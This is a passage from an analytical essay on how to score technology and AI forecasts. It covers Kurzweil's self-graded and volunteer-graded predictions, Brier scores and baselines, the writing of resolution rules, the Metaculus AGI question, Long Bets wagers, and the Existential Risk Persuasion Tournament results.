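Kurzweil first scored his predictions in reply to a blogger who had listed seven apparent failures. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010) reports that he rated 89 predictions "entirely correct", 13 "essentially correct" (due within a few years), three partially correct, two about ten years off, and one wrong. That October, Kurzweil's *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009 in the same book and rated 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and three wrong. The share rated entirely or essentially correct had dropped from 94% to 86%.

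Most of the gap between Kurzweil's 86% and the volunteers' 43% has to come from how people read his words, or from what they knew about the technology. Leniency about dates explains little of it. The 12 late predictions that Kurzweil counted as "essentially correct" add only eight points to his score, and Armstrong had allowed two extra years as well. Armstrong also split the text into 25 more statements than Kurzweil did, but if all 25 had failed, Kurzweil's 127 successes would still be 74% of the longer list. Without the 12 late ones, he would still have 67%.

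Kurzweil's defenses of particular predictions suggest that the reading of words did much of the work.

| Prediction for 2009 | Why Kurzweil counts it | What a stricter grader could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Personal computers are commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry | People carry phones in shirt pockets and wear iPods as pins | A phone in a pocket is not embedded in the shirt |
| Most portable computers have no keyboard | Cameras, music players and phones are portable computers | In 1999 "portable computer" suggested a laptop |
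| Three-dimensional chips are commonly used | Most image sensors and some other specialized chips use vertical stacking | A 2008 market survey expected them to reach only 6% of the non-memory chip market by 2015 |
| Some displays project images straight onto the eye | Such displays exist, and he never said they would be common | Few people have ever seen one |

Kurzweil's defense of his keyboard prediction is reasonable, since his full sentence was about devices that make phone calls and access the Web, and at least one of Armstrong's volunteers accepted the prediction. But he relies on the exact wording of his prediction about eye displays and asks for a generous reading of the one about clothing, and IEEE Spectrum objects to his doing both. A grader can avoid this inconsistency by choosing a literal or a generous reading before starting and applying it to every statement.

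The raters may have made mistakes too. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* suggested that some of them did not know how widely the newest products were used, and proposed showing them Kurzweil's arguments to see how many verdicts changed. This would take little effort and would distinguish raters who did not know the facts from those who interpreted the wording differently.

How a passage is split into predictions can change its score a lot. One volunteer marked "Intelligent roads are in use, primarily for long-distance travel" false and the next sentence, that local roads were still mostly conventional, true. Kurzweil gets half marks if the sentences count as two predictions and none if they count as one. Splitting can also hurt a forecaster who predicts an invention and three consequences of it. If the invention never appears, he has four failures instead of one.

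Like Kurzweil, another futurist graded himself kindly. In *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, he reports scoring his own team's forecasts from the 1990s as 66% correct and 22% essentially correct. Armstrong and colleagues conclude from Kurzweil's self-assessment that he makes poor use of feedback, so readers should pay more attention to his model than to his judgement. But Kurzweil may judge his forecasts differently in private than he does when defending them in public.

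### The predictions for 2019, and how far raters agreed

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, which he split into 105 statements. This time 34 people sent back ratings, 24 of them complete, for a total of 3,078 assessments. That is about 29 per statement, ten times as many as before. The verdicts were 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and about 50% false.

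*Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* told its assessors to judge whether each prediction was true in 2019, with no grace period and leaving aside the effects of COVID-19. This mattered because Kurzweil had predicted that most teaching and most meetings would be remote. Both predictions were false in 2019 and arguably true a year later, when the pandemic closed schools and offices. Allowing an extra year would have made them successes for a reason unrelated to his argument.

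Armstrong had enough ratings per statement to measure agreement, so he numbered the verdicts from 1 (true) to 5 (false) and calculated the standard deviation for each statement. It would be 0 if everyone agreed, 1.4 if the five verdicts were equally common, and 2 if half the raters said "true" and the other half "false". The average was 0.97. Raters agreed perfectly on five statements, most of them about virtual reality, and called all five false. They disagreed most, with a standard deviation of 1.7, about whether computation was "everywhere", so that a student's lack of a computer was "rarely an issue". The words "everywhere" and "rarely" are vague enough that raters could reach opposite verdicts about the same schools.

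The best-rated prediction, with an average of 1.3, was that the human underclass would still be an issue. *Kurzweil's predictions' individual scores* gives the average, the spread and the share of undecided ratings for every prediction, so readers can set aside those the raters disagreed on.

In *Futurist predictions* (2022), the software engineer Dan Luu objects to the 12% figure because it is the share of all *ratings* that were "true", not the share of *predictions* that were true. When Luu averaged the ratings for each statement, only three of the 105, or 3%, rounded to "true".

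Luu is right that people misread the 12%, but the 3% is misleading too. Suppose seven out of ten raters call a statement true, two call it weakly true and one calls it false. The average is 1.6, which rounds to "weakly true" even though most of them said "true". Averages rarely land at either end of a scale. Only 32 statements (30%) round to "false", although half of all ratings were "false". The other 70 statements fall in between, so averaging makes Kurzweil look both right and wrong less often. Giving each statement its most common rating would avoid this.

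Luu also dismisses the 2009 data as too sparse and says that raters picked statements arbitrarily. Three ratings per statement are indeed too few to settle any one prediction. But Armstrong gave each volunteer a separate random list and found only three departures from the assigned order. The skipping that looks arbitrary in a spreadsheet sorted by statement number may be a result of this randomization, which makes the overall shares more trustworthy.

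### Why reviews of futurists disagree

Luu also graded other forecasters, starting with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Many of their predictions were too vague or too distant to score. Of those that could be scored, Luu judged 3% of the physicist Michio Kaku's correct, 7% of Kurzweil's and 10% of Patrick Dixon's. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, reached a much more favorable conclusion in *The track record of futurists seems fine* (2022). He had asked Arb Research, a consultancy, to grade predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. According to Cold Takes, Karnofsky's blog, the firm took about eight weeks to search their work.

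Some of the disagreement comes from how lenient the graders were. Arb sorted predictions into "unambiguously right", "unambiguously wrong" and a middle group of ambiguous cases and near misses. Karnofsky left out the middle group, while Luu left out only the ambiguous cases and counted near misses as misses. If a writer had 40 hits, 40 misses and 20 near misses, Karnofsky's rule would give 50% and Luu's 40%. Arb also counted a prediction that something "may well" happen as right, while Luu, like Kent, would not score it.

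Leniency can't explain the whole difference, though, because Luu accepts that the three novelists would still score well above the futurists on a stricter count. Selection probably explains some of the rest. Karnofsky wanted people who had been reasonably thoughtful about technologies somewhat like AI and who were not famous merely for having been right. Wikipedia's list doesn't depend on whether the predictions came true either, but it contains people who became known as futurists, and a career in futurism may reward startling claims.

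Luu did find accurate forecasters, but he had to pick them from memory, which he acknowledges could bias the comparison. One was the programmer Steve Yegge, who scored 4.5 out of nine on predictions he made in 2004, mostly about the next five to ten years of computing. Luu credits Yegge's deep knowledge of the industry and his willingness to criticize his own mistakes. Yegge thought, for example, that his graders had been too generous. Knowing the field and criticizing your own mistakes is sensible advice, but nine predictions are far too few to support it.

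The predictions also differed in difficulty. Luu's 7% for Kurzweil comes from four successes among 59 predictions on a Wikipedia list that covered several of Kurzweil's books. It does not contradict the volunteers' 43% or 27%, because they graded a different sample, the 172 statements for 2009. Karnofsky used Armstrong's two gradings to rate Kurzweil somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine". He made some allowance for Kurzweil's boldness, but Luu replied that the successes were mostly boring predictions, such as that cochlear implants would be widely used by 2019.

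### What a hit rate leaves out

Armstrong wrote that even a 30% success rate was much better than chance, since these weren't yes-or-no questions. When a commenter asked what the chance rate was and how he had calculated it, Armstrong replied that this was a subjective impression, because the predictions were too varied and ambiguous to establish a base rate. His instructions had also ruled out marking predictions down for being trivial, so "Computers will get faster" would have been graded as fully correct.

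Interpreting a hit rate requires knowing how likely the predictions looked beforehand. In the invented example below, a timid forecaster and a bold one each make twenty independent predictions. Before any of the outcomes are known, a well-informed outsider assigns each prediction a probability.

| | Timid forecaster | Bold forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider's probability for each prediction | 95% | 10% |
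| Hits the outsider expects | 19 | 2 |
| Actual hits | 19 | 8 |
| Hit rate | 95% | 40% |
| Outsider's Brier score | 0.048 | 0.33 |
| Brier score if every prediction gets the forecaster's hit rate | 0.048 | 0.24 |

The timid forecaster has far more hits, but the outsider learns nothing new from his list. The bold forecaster is wrong more often than right, yet an outsider who had raised his probabilities from 10% to 40% because of her forecasts would have cut his penalty by more than a quarter. If the outsider's 10% had been correct, her chance of getting eight or more hits by luck would have been only about 1 in 2,400.

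She still has to say how sure she is. If she presents all twenty predictions as certain and the outsider believes her, his Brier score is 0.60, far worse than if he had kept his own estimate of 10%. She improves on that estimate only if the probability she gives is below 70%. Kurzweil wrote most of his predictions as flat statements, so even a reader who thinks he had insight should discount them heavily.

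We can't fill in this table for Kurzweil because nobody recorded an outsider's probabilities in 1999. If informed readers would have given his statements a 15% chance on average, the volunteers' 43% is impressive. If they would have said 50%, it is slightly worse than expected. Asking people for those probabilities now doesn't work well because they know what happened. One of the volunteers, commenting on *Assessing Kurzweil*, thought it "very obvious" that China would become a powerful economic player, but wondered whether it seemed obvious only because it had happened. Another commenter replied that China could have stalled as Japan did in the 1990s.

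Documents from the time are a better guide to how hard a prediction was to make. Kurzweil's admirers praise him for predicting in 1990 that people would use portable computers to reach networks of libraries and databases. IEEE Spectrum points out that France had been handing out free terminals since 1981, and that by 1987 the French were using nearly three million of them to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers. Kurzweil's prediction was correct, but someone who read newspapers could have predicted much of the same thing. Notes that readers made at the time would be even better evidence. One commenter remembered reading Kurzweil's book in high school and marking the predictions he agreed with in the margins. A few hundred such copies would provide the missing baseline of how many readers agreed with each prediction at the time.

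For forecasts that are still open, a grader can ask outsiders for their probabilities now and keep them. These probabilities also help identify anyone who pads a list with safe predictions. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his bets, and Luu explains that Caplan mostly takes the safe side against people who have made rash claims. His record is good evidence that he can recognize a bad bet, but little evidence of whether he could foresee a big change before it became likely.

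### From ten years to thirty

Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, asked a panel of experts what research on AI forecasting should come first. The panel placed checking partly resolved forecasts among the highest priorities. Graders would like to know whether a person's good score on ten-year forecasts is a reason to trust their thirty-year ones.

Kurzweil's predictions allow a rare comparison because he made both sets in the same book by the same method. The share rated "true" or "weakly true" fell from 43% at ten years to 24% at twenty, and the share rated "false" rose from 32% to about 50%. The second grading had no grace period, which probably explains some of the fall, and it used different raters. But the fall is large and in the direction one would expect if errors grow with time.

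Philip Tetlock found something similar in politics and economics, where experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years out. Luu quotes Tetlock as writing that there is no evidence that anyone can predict geopolitical or economic events ten years ahead, apart from the obvious and the occasional lucky hit. Luu thinks technology may be more predictable, because its forecasters often need to say only whether a trend will continue, while Tetlock's had to foresee events like the Arab Spring. Luu's best evidence is a set of memos from the 1990s in which Microsoft's leaders foresaw how the Web browser would become a platform to rival Windows, but nobody can score the memos because they contain no dates.

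In 1995, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig published a plot of the best chess programs' ratings since 1965 and correctly predicted that one would overtake Kasparov in 1997. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite this forecast as a success, but it doesn't help much here because it shows only that a measured trend can be reliable two years ahead.

A more encouraging reading of Kurzweil's record is that he was early rather than wrong. A commenter who looked through his 2019 predictions in 2020 thought the software predictions had done much better than the hardware ones. Speech recognition and live machine translation had only recently become good enough, and the commenter doubted that anyone in 1999 could have predicted this just by extrapolating from the methods of the time. This is one person's impression, but it concerns the predictions closest to AI.

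If Kurzweil is always ten years early, his predictions for 2019 should be mostly true in 2029. If everything takes twice as long as he expects, they should be mostly true in 2039. Grading his predictions for 2009 can't distinguish these theories, since both imply that those predictions would come true around 2019. Armstrong suggested grading the 2019 list again in 2029 and 2039. He also noted that many of the statements will stay true once they become true, so the score should rise over time under almost any theory. A higher score in 2029 would therefore not by itself vindicate Kurzweil.

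Whether a forecast runs late by a fixed number of years or in proportion to its length makes a large difference over thirty years. Suppose a forecaster expects computers to double in power every year, but each doubling really takes 1.2 years. The level he predicted for year ten arrives in year twelve, and a grader who allows two years of error marks him right, but the level he predicted for year thirty arrives six years late. If the grader recorded only that the first prediction passed, readers can't see the error that would have warned them about his longer forecasts. Graders should therefore record the year in which each prediction came true, as well as whether it passed.

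The roboticist Rodney Brooks has made his own predictions easier to grade. In *Predictions Scorecard*, he dates them with "by" or "no earlier than", sometimes using both to set a window, and colors each one according to whether he was right, too optimistic or too pessimistic. He made the predictions on January 1, 2018, and in *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* (Brooks, 2020) he repeats his promise to review them every year for 32 years. He wanted to slow down other people's expectations. Many of his successes may therefore be of Caplan's kind, and a grader would still need an outsider's probabilities to judge how much credit they deserve.

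On current evidence, a good score at ten years gives some support to a thirty-year forecast that extends the same measured trend, if the early predictions came true on time and not just within the tolerance. A good early score gives much less support to claims about how people will use the technology, which is where Kurzweil's virtual reality predictions failed. His 2029 predictions come due in three years, so there is still time to ask outsiders how likely they think each one is.

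## Writing the question before the outcome: resolution rules and bets

More than a decade after Kurzweil wrote his predictions, volunteers had to decide what he had meant by "common". A forecaster can spare graders this work by writing the resolution criteria along with the prediction. Other people can then assign probabilities to the same event before the outcome is known, which gives graders the baseline that Kurzweil's graders lacked.

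Some prominent forecasters still publish predictions without resolution rules. In October 2026 the investor Nathan Benaich published his annual State of AI Report with nine predictions for the next twelve months, the last of which was "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that Benaich did not define AGI (artificial general intelligence). A group of researchers had already argued in the journal Nature that current systems qualify, according to EuroZprávy.cz's *Je hotovo. Umělá inteligence dosáhla lidské úrovně, tvrdí část vědců*. An expert panel that Lee cites used a much stricter definition and gave a median date of 2050. Depending on the definition, the prediction had either come true before Benaich made it or will probably fail. Benaich grades his predictions every year and checks all of a prediction's conditions, not just the easiest, but "AGI 2027" has no conditions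 to check.

### From "slow take-off" to world output

"Take-off" is the period in which AI would go from roughly human level to far beyond it. Whether it takes years or weeks matters because people would have time to react to a slow one. But the question "Will there be a slow take-off?" is too vague to settle. A common replacement is "Will world output double within four years before it first doubles within one?" Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, close to the recent rate, doubling takes about 23 years.

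The new question keeps the order of events, which determines whether people get a warning. It also uses a quantity that statisticians already estimate, without requiring a definition of intelligence. But it no longer mentions AI. Machines could become far more capable than people, or even seize power, before the economic statistics showed anything unusual. Or AI could improve gradually in laboratories while regulation kept it out of the economy, and output could jump when the rules changed.

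The wording also has a gap. If output stays flat for three years and doubles in the fourth, it has doubled over both the four-year period and the one-year period, and both end at the same moment. The rules should therefore require the four-year period to end before the one-year period begins, and they should name the source of the output figures.

Other conversions have different drawbacks. Forecasters in 2019 could ask whether, by the end of 2020, a program would match AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II player, using less than $10,000 of computing. They could score that quickly, but the answer would reveal little about take-off. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a 2023 list commissioned by Open Philanthropy, asks how long it will take to get from automating 15% of labor to automating 60%. It measures automation by the drop in hours people need to produce what they produced in 2023. This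 question is closer to the original concern, but resolving it may require a small research project.

### The clairvoyance test

Decision analysts check the wording of a question by imagining a clairvoyant who knows every future fact but can't read the questioner's mind. The question passes if she could answer it without asking what anyone meant. Anything she would have to ask points to a missing rule. For example, she would have to ask how slow a slow take-off is, and whether the two periods in the question about doublings may overlap.

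Even experienced forecasters miss some ambiguities. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster revisits her January prediction that AIs would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After a run of news about AI proving theorems, she decided that the prediction had clearly failed, then found the result more ambiguous. A clairvoyant asked to judge the prediction in January might have needed to know which journals count as "top", how much of the work a person could do, and whether acceptance is enough.

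A question can pass the test and still not be worth asking. For example, the clairvoyant could say exactly how many research papers will contain the word "intelligence" in 2030.

### Six ways a question goes wrong

In 2019 Parallel, a small forecasting company, released a database of 76 questions about AI and a catalogue of the ways such questions fail. The faulty questions below come from the catalogue or closely follow it. The repairs are illustrations, and most could still be improved.

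| Failure | Faulty question | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity: a key term has several meanings | Will there be AGI by 2027? | By the end of 2027, will one AI system beat the median professional on at least 90% of a list of tasks published today? |
| Underspecification: the rules omit some possible outcomes | Will a journal article find that commercial speech recognition is better than people? | Will a commercial system make fewer errors than professional transcribers, in total, on a named set of recordings? |
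| Spurious resolution: an event fits the words but not the intention | Will a government nationalize an AI lab by 2024? | Will a government take majority ownership of a company whose main business is developing AI by 2024? |
| Trivial pathway: the answer depends on something uninteresting | When will a program with no hard-coded knowledge beat every human at Angry Birds? | When will a panel of experts judge that a competent team with $1 million could build such a program? |
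| Failed parameter tuning: the threshold makes the answer obvious | Will global investment in AI research be under $100 trillion in 2021? | Will it be under $100 billion? |
| Bad incentives: the best-scoring answer is not the honest one | Will the world end in 2024? | Will an accident caused by an AI system kill at least 1,000 people in 2024? |

The clairvoyant would catch the first two failures. She would ask how to resolve the question if an article finds that the speech software is better at transcribing business meetings but worse at most other things. She could answer the other four questions without asking for clarification, so their flaws are easier to miss. For example, if the US government had rescued General Motors by nationalizing it, she would have had to answer "yes" to the question about AI labs, because the company had a division working on self-driving cars.

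Questions waste the most effort when they can resolve for trivial reasons, such as nobody working on the problem. Few people were working on AI for Angry Birds, and results in its yearly competition had declined at times, so a forecaster would do better to find out whether anyone with money cared about the game than to study what makes it hard for machines.

The last failure arises because the Brier score rewards honesty only if somebody can apply it whichever way the event turns out. Nobody would be left after the end of the world to penalize a forecaster who had given it too low a probability. If the world survives, a forecast of zero gets the best score, so a forecaster who cares only about her score should forecast zero. The repair is to ask about a smaller disaster that would leave people alive to keep score, but this leaves the original question unanswered.

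### A shared vocabulary and a panel of judges

Writing one good question can take many hours, and Parallel guessed that AI Impacts might need answers to between 1,400 and 42,000 uncertain claims. The Good Judgment Project had answered about 500 questions in four years. In 2019 the obvious way to save labor was to reuse definitions, though language models have since begun to write questions automatically.

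Parallel's *The AI Forecasting Dictionary* (2019) offered standard definitions that anyone could adopt by tagging a prediction with the version number, so that later improvements to a definition would not change what earlier forecasters had predicted. Writers could mark a word with a caret if they wanted to depart from its definition.

One entry defines a job as "automatable" once a machine can outperform the median-skilled employee, with at most six months of training, at no more than 10,000 times that employee's cost. Elevator operators met this definition in 2019, while ambulance drivers and epidemiologists did not. The definition is precise, but it could mislead someone who sees only the forecast, because few employers would pay 10,000 times a worker's wages for a machine. A job could therefore be "automatable" decades before anyone loses it.

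Parallel's second project, the AI Forecasting Resolution Council, was a group of volunteers with technical expertise who would rule on questions that no published result could settle. Suppose someone predicted in 2000 that by 2020 a program would learn superhuman Othello purely by playing against itself. DeepMind's AlphaZero method could very plausibly have done this, but if nobody tried, the prediction would be false. The council could instead judge whether an attempt with 2020 technology would almost certainly have succeeded. It could also compare results from different benchmarks and decide what counts as hard-coded knowledge.

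The database used expert panels as a fallback. One question was whether a neural network would score at least 70% on a high school mathematics exam by 2021. The answer would be yes if a model reached that score on a named set of problems, or if experts were 95% sure that a competent lab could build a model that would. The second condition prevents the answer from being no just because nobody tried, but forecasters then have to predict the experts' opinions as well as the progress of AI.

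Neither project seems to have become a standard. Parallel launched both as beta versions, and in 2025 the Dictionary's page still listed v0.3.0 as the latest release, with a 2019 copyright notice. In 2023, *AI safety forecasting questions* again proposed a "resolution council" and wrote many of its questions to rely on one, which suggests that no established council was available. The idea survives on a smaller scale in questions and bets that name their own judges.

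### Metaculus and "weakly general AI"

One such question is among the most quoted forecasts in the field. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, put it on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, on January 18, 2020. An early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, sets these requirements:

| Component | What the system must do |
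|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize |
| Common sense | Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, puzzles about what a pronoun refers to |
| Mathematics | Match the 75th percentile of students on the SAT mathematics section from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data |
| Game | Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of under 100 hours of play |
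| Unity | Do all this as one system, able for example to explain its SAT reasoning |

A demonstration can settle the question, and so can a credible statement by the developers that their system meets the criteria. If people disagree, the author and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote.

The rules require a system to perform only four tasks that are easy for a typical college graduate, but many readers take the forecast to be about something bigger. The Decoder, a news site, wrote that such a system should perform "all the tasks that a typical college graduate can easily perform". Critics have argued that a developer could satisfy the unity clause by training a single language model on those four tasks, without making the model any more general.

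The conversation test may make that strategy harder. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that it is the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one. Unlike a fixed exam, judges who are trying to expose a machine can change their approach when it adapts. So the four tests probably require more general ability than the critics suggest, but much less than a college graduate has.

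For trivial reasons, the question could also stay open for years after AI systems had acquired the abilities it was meant to detect. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, which very probably include more than ten SAT exams, so a strict judge could disqualify most models. Developers also have little commercial reason to enter a model in all four tests.

People often cite the median forecast as a sign of how AI is progressing. In July 2025, the median for Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was May 2027. It had moved to 2028 by June 2026 and back to 2027 by October 26, 2026.

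| Date of reading | Median | Middle half of the forecast | Time left until the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | May 2, 2027 | December 28, 2025 to May 9, 2030 | 21–22 months |
| October 30, 2025 | October 17, 2027 | Not shown | Almost 24 months |
| June 20, 2026 | June 23, 2028 | November 11, 2026 to March 2032 | 24 months |
| October 26, 2026 | September 3, 2027 | September 23, 2026 to November 1, 2029 | About 10 months |

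The median could have slipped into 2028 without any bad news to reduce confidence in AI progress. In the first three readings it was about two years away, so it moved roughly with the calendar. The July 2025 forecast gave a 25% chance to dates up to December 28, 2025. Someone who held that forecast and then learned only that no such system had appeared by that day would have to discard the first quarter of the probability. The new median would be the date by which the old forecast had reached 62.5%. If the probability were spread evenly between the old median and the 75th percentile, that date would be in November 2028.

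The slip shows that forecasters had seen nothing to make them expect the event much sooner. It can't show whether progress slowed, which requirement they thought was delaying the event, or whether they had changed their minds about AI or about the rules.

The return to 2027 is more informative because it goes against this drift. Over the same four months, the median for a separate, more demanding question about "general AI" moved from February 2033 to November 2030. This suggests that forecasters had revised their view of AI progress and weren't just reading one set of rules differently.

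The latest forecast also puts a quarter of its probability on dates before September 23, 2026, more than a month before the forecast was read. This can be reasonable if forecasters believe that a qualifying system already exists, because the rules set the resolution date at the first public description of a system that judges later accept. Some of that probability may also come from people who haven't updated their forecasts.

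### Making two people agree on terms

Two people who bet against each other must agree on the wording of the question, whereas forecasters in a crowd can only accept the wording they are given or stay away. Each bettor also has a reason to look for loopholes that favor the other. Stewart Brand and Kevin Kelly founded Long Bets for bets of this kind. According to Wired, the plan was to keep the terms of each bet public, whether it took five years or five decades to settle.

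In the first bet on the site, Kapor and Kurzweil's *Bet 1* (2002), the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bets that no computer will have passed the Turing test by 2029, and Ray Kurzweil bets that one will. The loser's $20,000 goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

Turing didn't say how to choose the judges or how many games to play, so Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor wrote detailed rules for their bet. Under *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), three judges each chat by text with the machine and three people, spending two hours with each. The machine must convince at least two judges that it is human, and it must also do well when the judges rank all four by how human they seem. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* notes that only a test arranged by the Long Now Foundation, which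 runs Long Bets, can decide the bet, so GPT-4.5's success in five-minute games doesn't count.

The rules have already prevented one premature argument. In 2014 people claimed that a chat program called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil stood to gain from agreeing, but he found the program lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). The bet is still open. In September 2025, the 524 forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning. The bet's one-sentence summary doesn't make clear whether "by 2029" includes 2029 itself, but the Metaculus question takes it to mean before 2030.

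*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* describes a shorter bet, made on December 30, 2024, between Gary Marcus, a scientist and well-known skeptic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They listed ten tasks. If AI systems can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

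The tasks range from following the plot of a new film to making "Nobel-caliber" discoveries. Three of the ten require work worthy of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel prize. Completing the other seven isn't enough, so Brundage needs at least one of these three, and the bet may depend on how the judges interpret "Pulitzer-caliber". The two men gave the judges broad discretion and told them to consider whether a task is feasible with roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. This test covers tasks nobody has bothered to attempt, as Parallel's council was meant to do.

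They still had to revise the terms after writing them. They specified that the biographies and obituaries in one task should match those in The New York Times, and after a mathematician raised concerns, they narrowed a task about turning mathematical proofs into a form computers can check. The new version requires success on 20 papers out of 20, but one of its limits is still listed as "TBA".

Brundage risks $20,000 to win $2,000, so he should think he has at least a 91% chance of winning. Marcus could accept these odds as long as he thought Brundage's chance was below 91%, so they show almost nothing about what Marcus believes, and the two men warn readers not to infer his beliefs from them. Both have also promised to donate their sums whatever happens, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity.

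The bet runs until the end of 2027. In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning, but that was before nearly all the models of 2025 and 2026 were released.

### Where bets stop working

Bets work badly for distant outcomes. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* points out that gamblers in prediction markets don't want to wait fifty years for a payoff. A dollar invested at 4% a year would grow to about seven dollars in that time, so a bettor who has to lock up her stake needs a large edge to do better than investing it. Long Bets partly avoids this problem because its bettors stake their reputations as well as money for charity.

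Bets on catastrophe have the same defect as the question about the end of the world, since a winner who is dead can't collect. The skeptic can pay first, and the pessimist repays the money with interest if the catastrophe hasn't happened by an agreed date. But the skeptic has to trust someone who expects never to have to repay. The terms also depend on how much each side values having money now, so they don't translate directly into a probability.

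Even a bet on a survivable disaster can mislead people about what the bettors believe. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, one party thinks a crash by 2029 is likely but treats the bet as a hedge. If the market crashes, he plans to use his winnings to fund organizing against weakened AI companies. Because money would be especially useful to him after a crash, he might accept odds that his beliefs alone wouldn't justify.

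### Does precision make questions less relevant?

Most of these repairs move the question away from what people originally wanted to know. People who worry about a sudden take-off don't much care about world output, and people who fear AI aren't worried about its ability to play Montezuma's Revenge. One could object that insisting on precision leads forecasters to answer different questions from the ones people care about, even if their answers are accurate.

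A common approach is to ask several imperfect questions about the same concept. *AI safety forecasting questions*, for example, covers the speed of AI progress with questions about the computing used in the largest training run, benchmark scores, the share of patents generated mainly by AI, and the hours people will spend overseeing AI models.

How much this helps depends on whether the questions fail for different reasons. Suppose a reader gives a slow take-off a 50% chance. Each of her three indicator questions has an 80% chance of resolving yes if the take-off is slow and a 30% chance if it isn't. One yes raises her probability to 73%. Three raise it to 95% if the indicators' errors are independent. But if all three depend on the same economic statistics, the second and third answers may add nothing, in which case she should stay at 73%. Three benchmark questions could likewise all mislead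 her if developers trained their models to do well on benchmarks.

The reader also has to decide in advance what each combination of answers would mean. Otherwise she can wait for the results and then claim that the question that supported her view was the important one. Suppose automation spreads gradually but output jumps within a single year. An optimist could call that a slow take-off and a pessimist could call it a fast one, and both could cite a question with clear resolution criteria.

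The objection therefore holds for single questions but is much weaker against a well-chosen set. Some concepts may still have no good indicators that resolve soon enough to be useful. *AI safety forecasting questions* keeps some important questions it considers too hard to resolve, and suggests paying forecasters for their estimates anyway. Nobody can score those estimates, so readers have to judge the reasoning behind them. Forecasters can also look for near-term questions whose answers would change their view of a distant one, and arrange them in conditional trees.

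## Scoring expert panels, and testing disputes about distant events

Once questions have written rules, organizers can ask many people the same questions and compare their scores. In 2018 and 2019, Metaculus and the AI Index, a Stanford project that tracks the field, ran a tournament of 100 questions about AI that drew about 2,700 predictions. The average Brier score in early results was 0.146. That is better than the 0.25 earned by forecasting 50% on every question, but if only 18% of the scored questions had resolved yes, forecasting 18% on every question would have scored about the same. Later organizers recruited people with different kinds of expertise to find out whose forecasts were better.

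### Experts and superforecasters in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts) or experts on a relevant subject such as AI or pandemics, according to FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The tournament had four stages. It rewarded both accuracy and written arguments that improved other people's forecasts, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

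By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score that models reached on MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score they reached on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
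| Score they reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The first three rows need care because the threshold is whatever score the models reached. If the figures are the chances of a score at least that high, even a well-calibrated forecaster would give a figure below 10% about one time in ten. Four low figures out of four are harder to explain as bad luck, although a single burst of fast progress could have caused them all.

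The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, but that may only be because they were more optimistic about technology in general. They were also more optimistic about climate technology, and their forecasts there were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

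FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that chance could explain. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

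Individual forecasters still failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits both rules. Predicting no change would have been a bad way to forecast the AI benchmarks, so the trend is a better baseline for grading AI forecasts. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend.

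### A panel that answers every month

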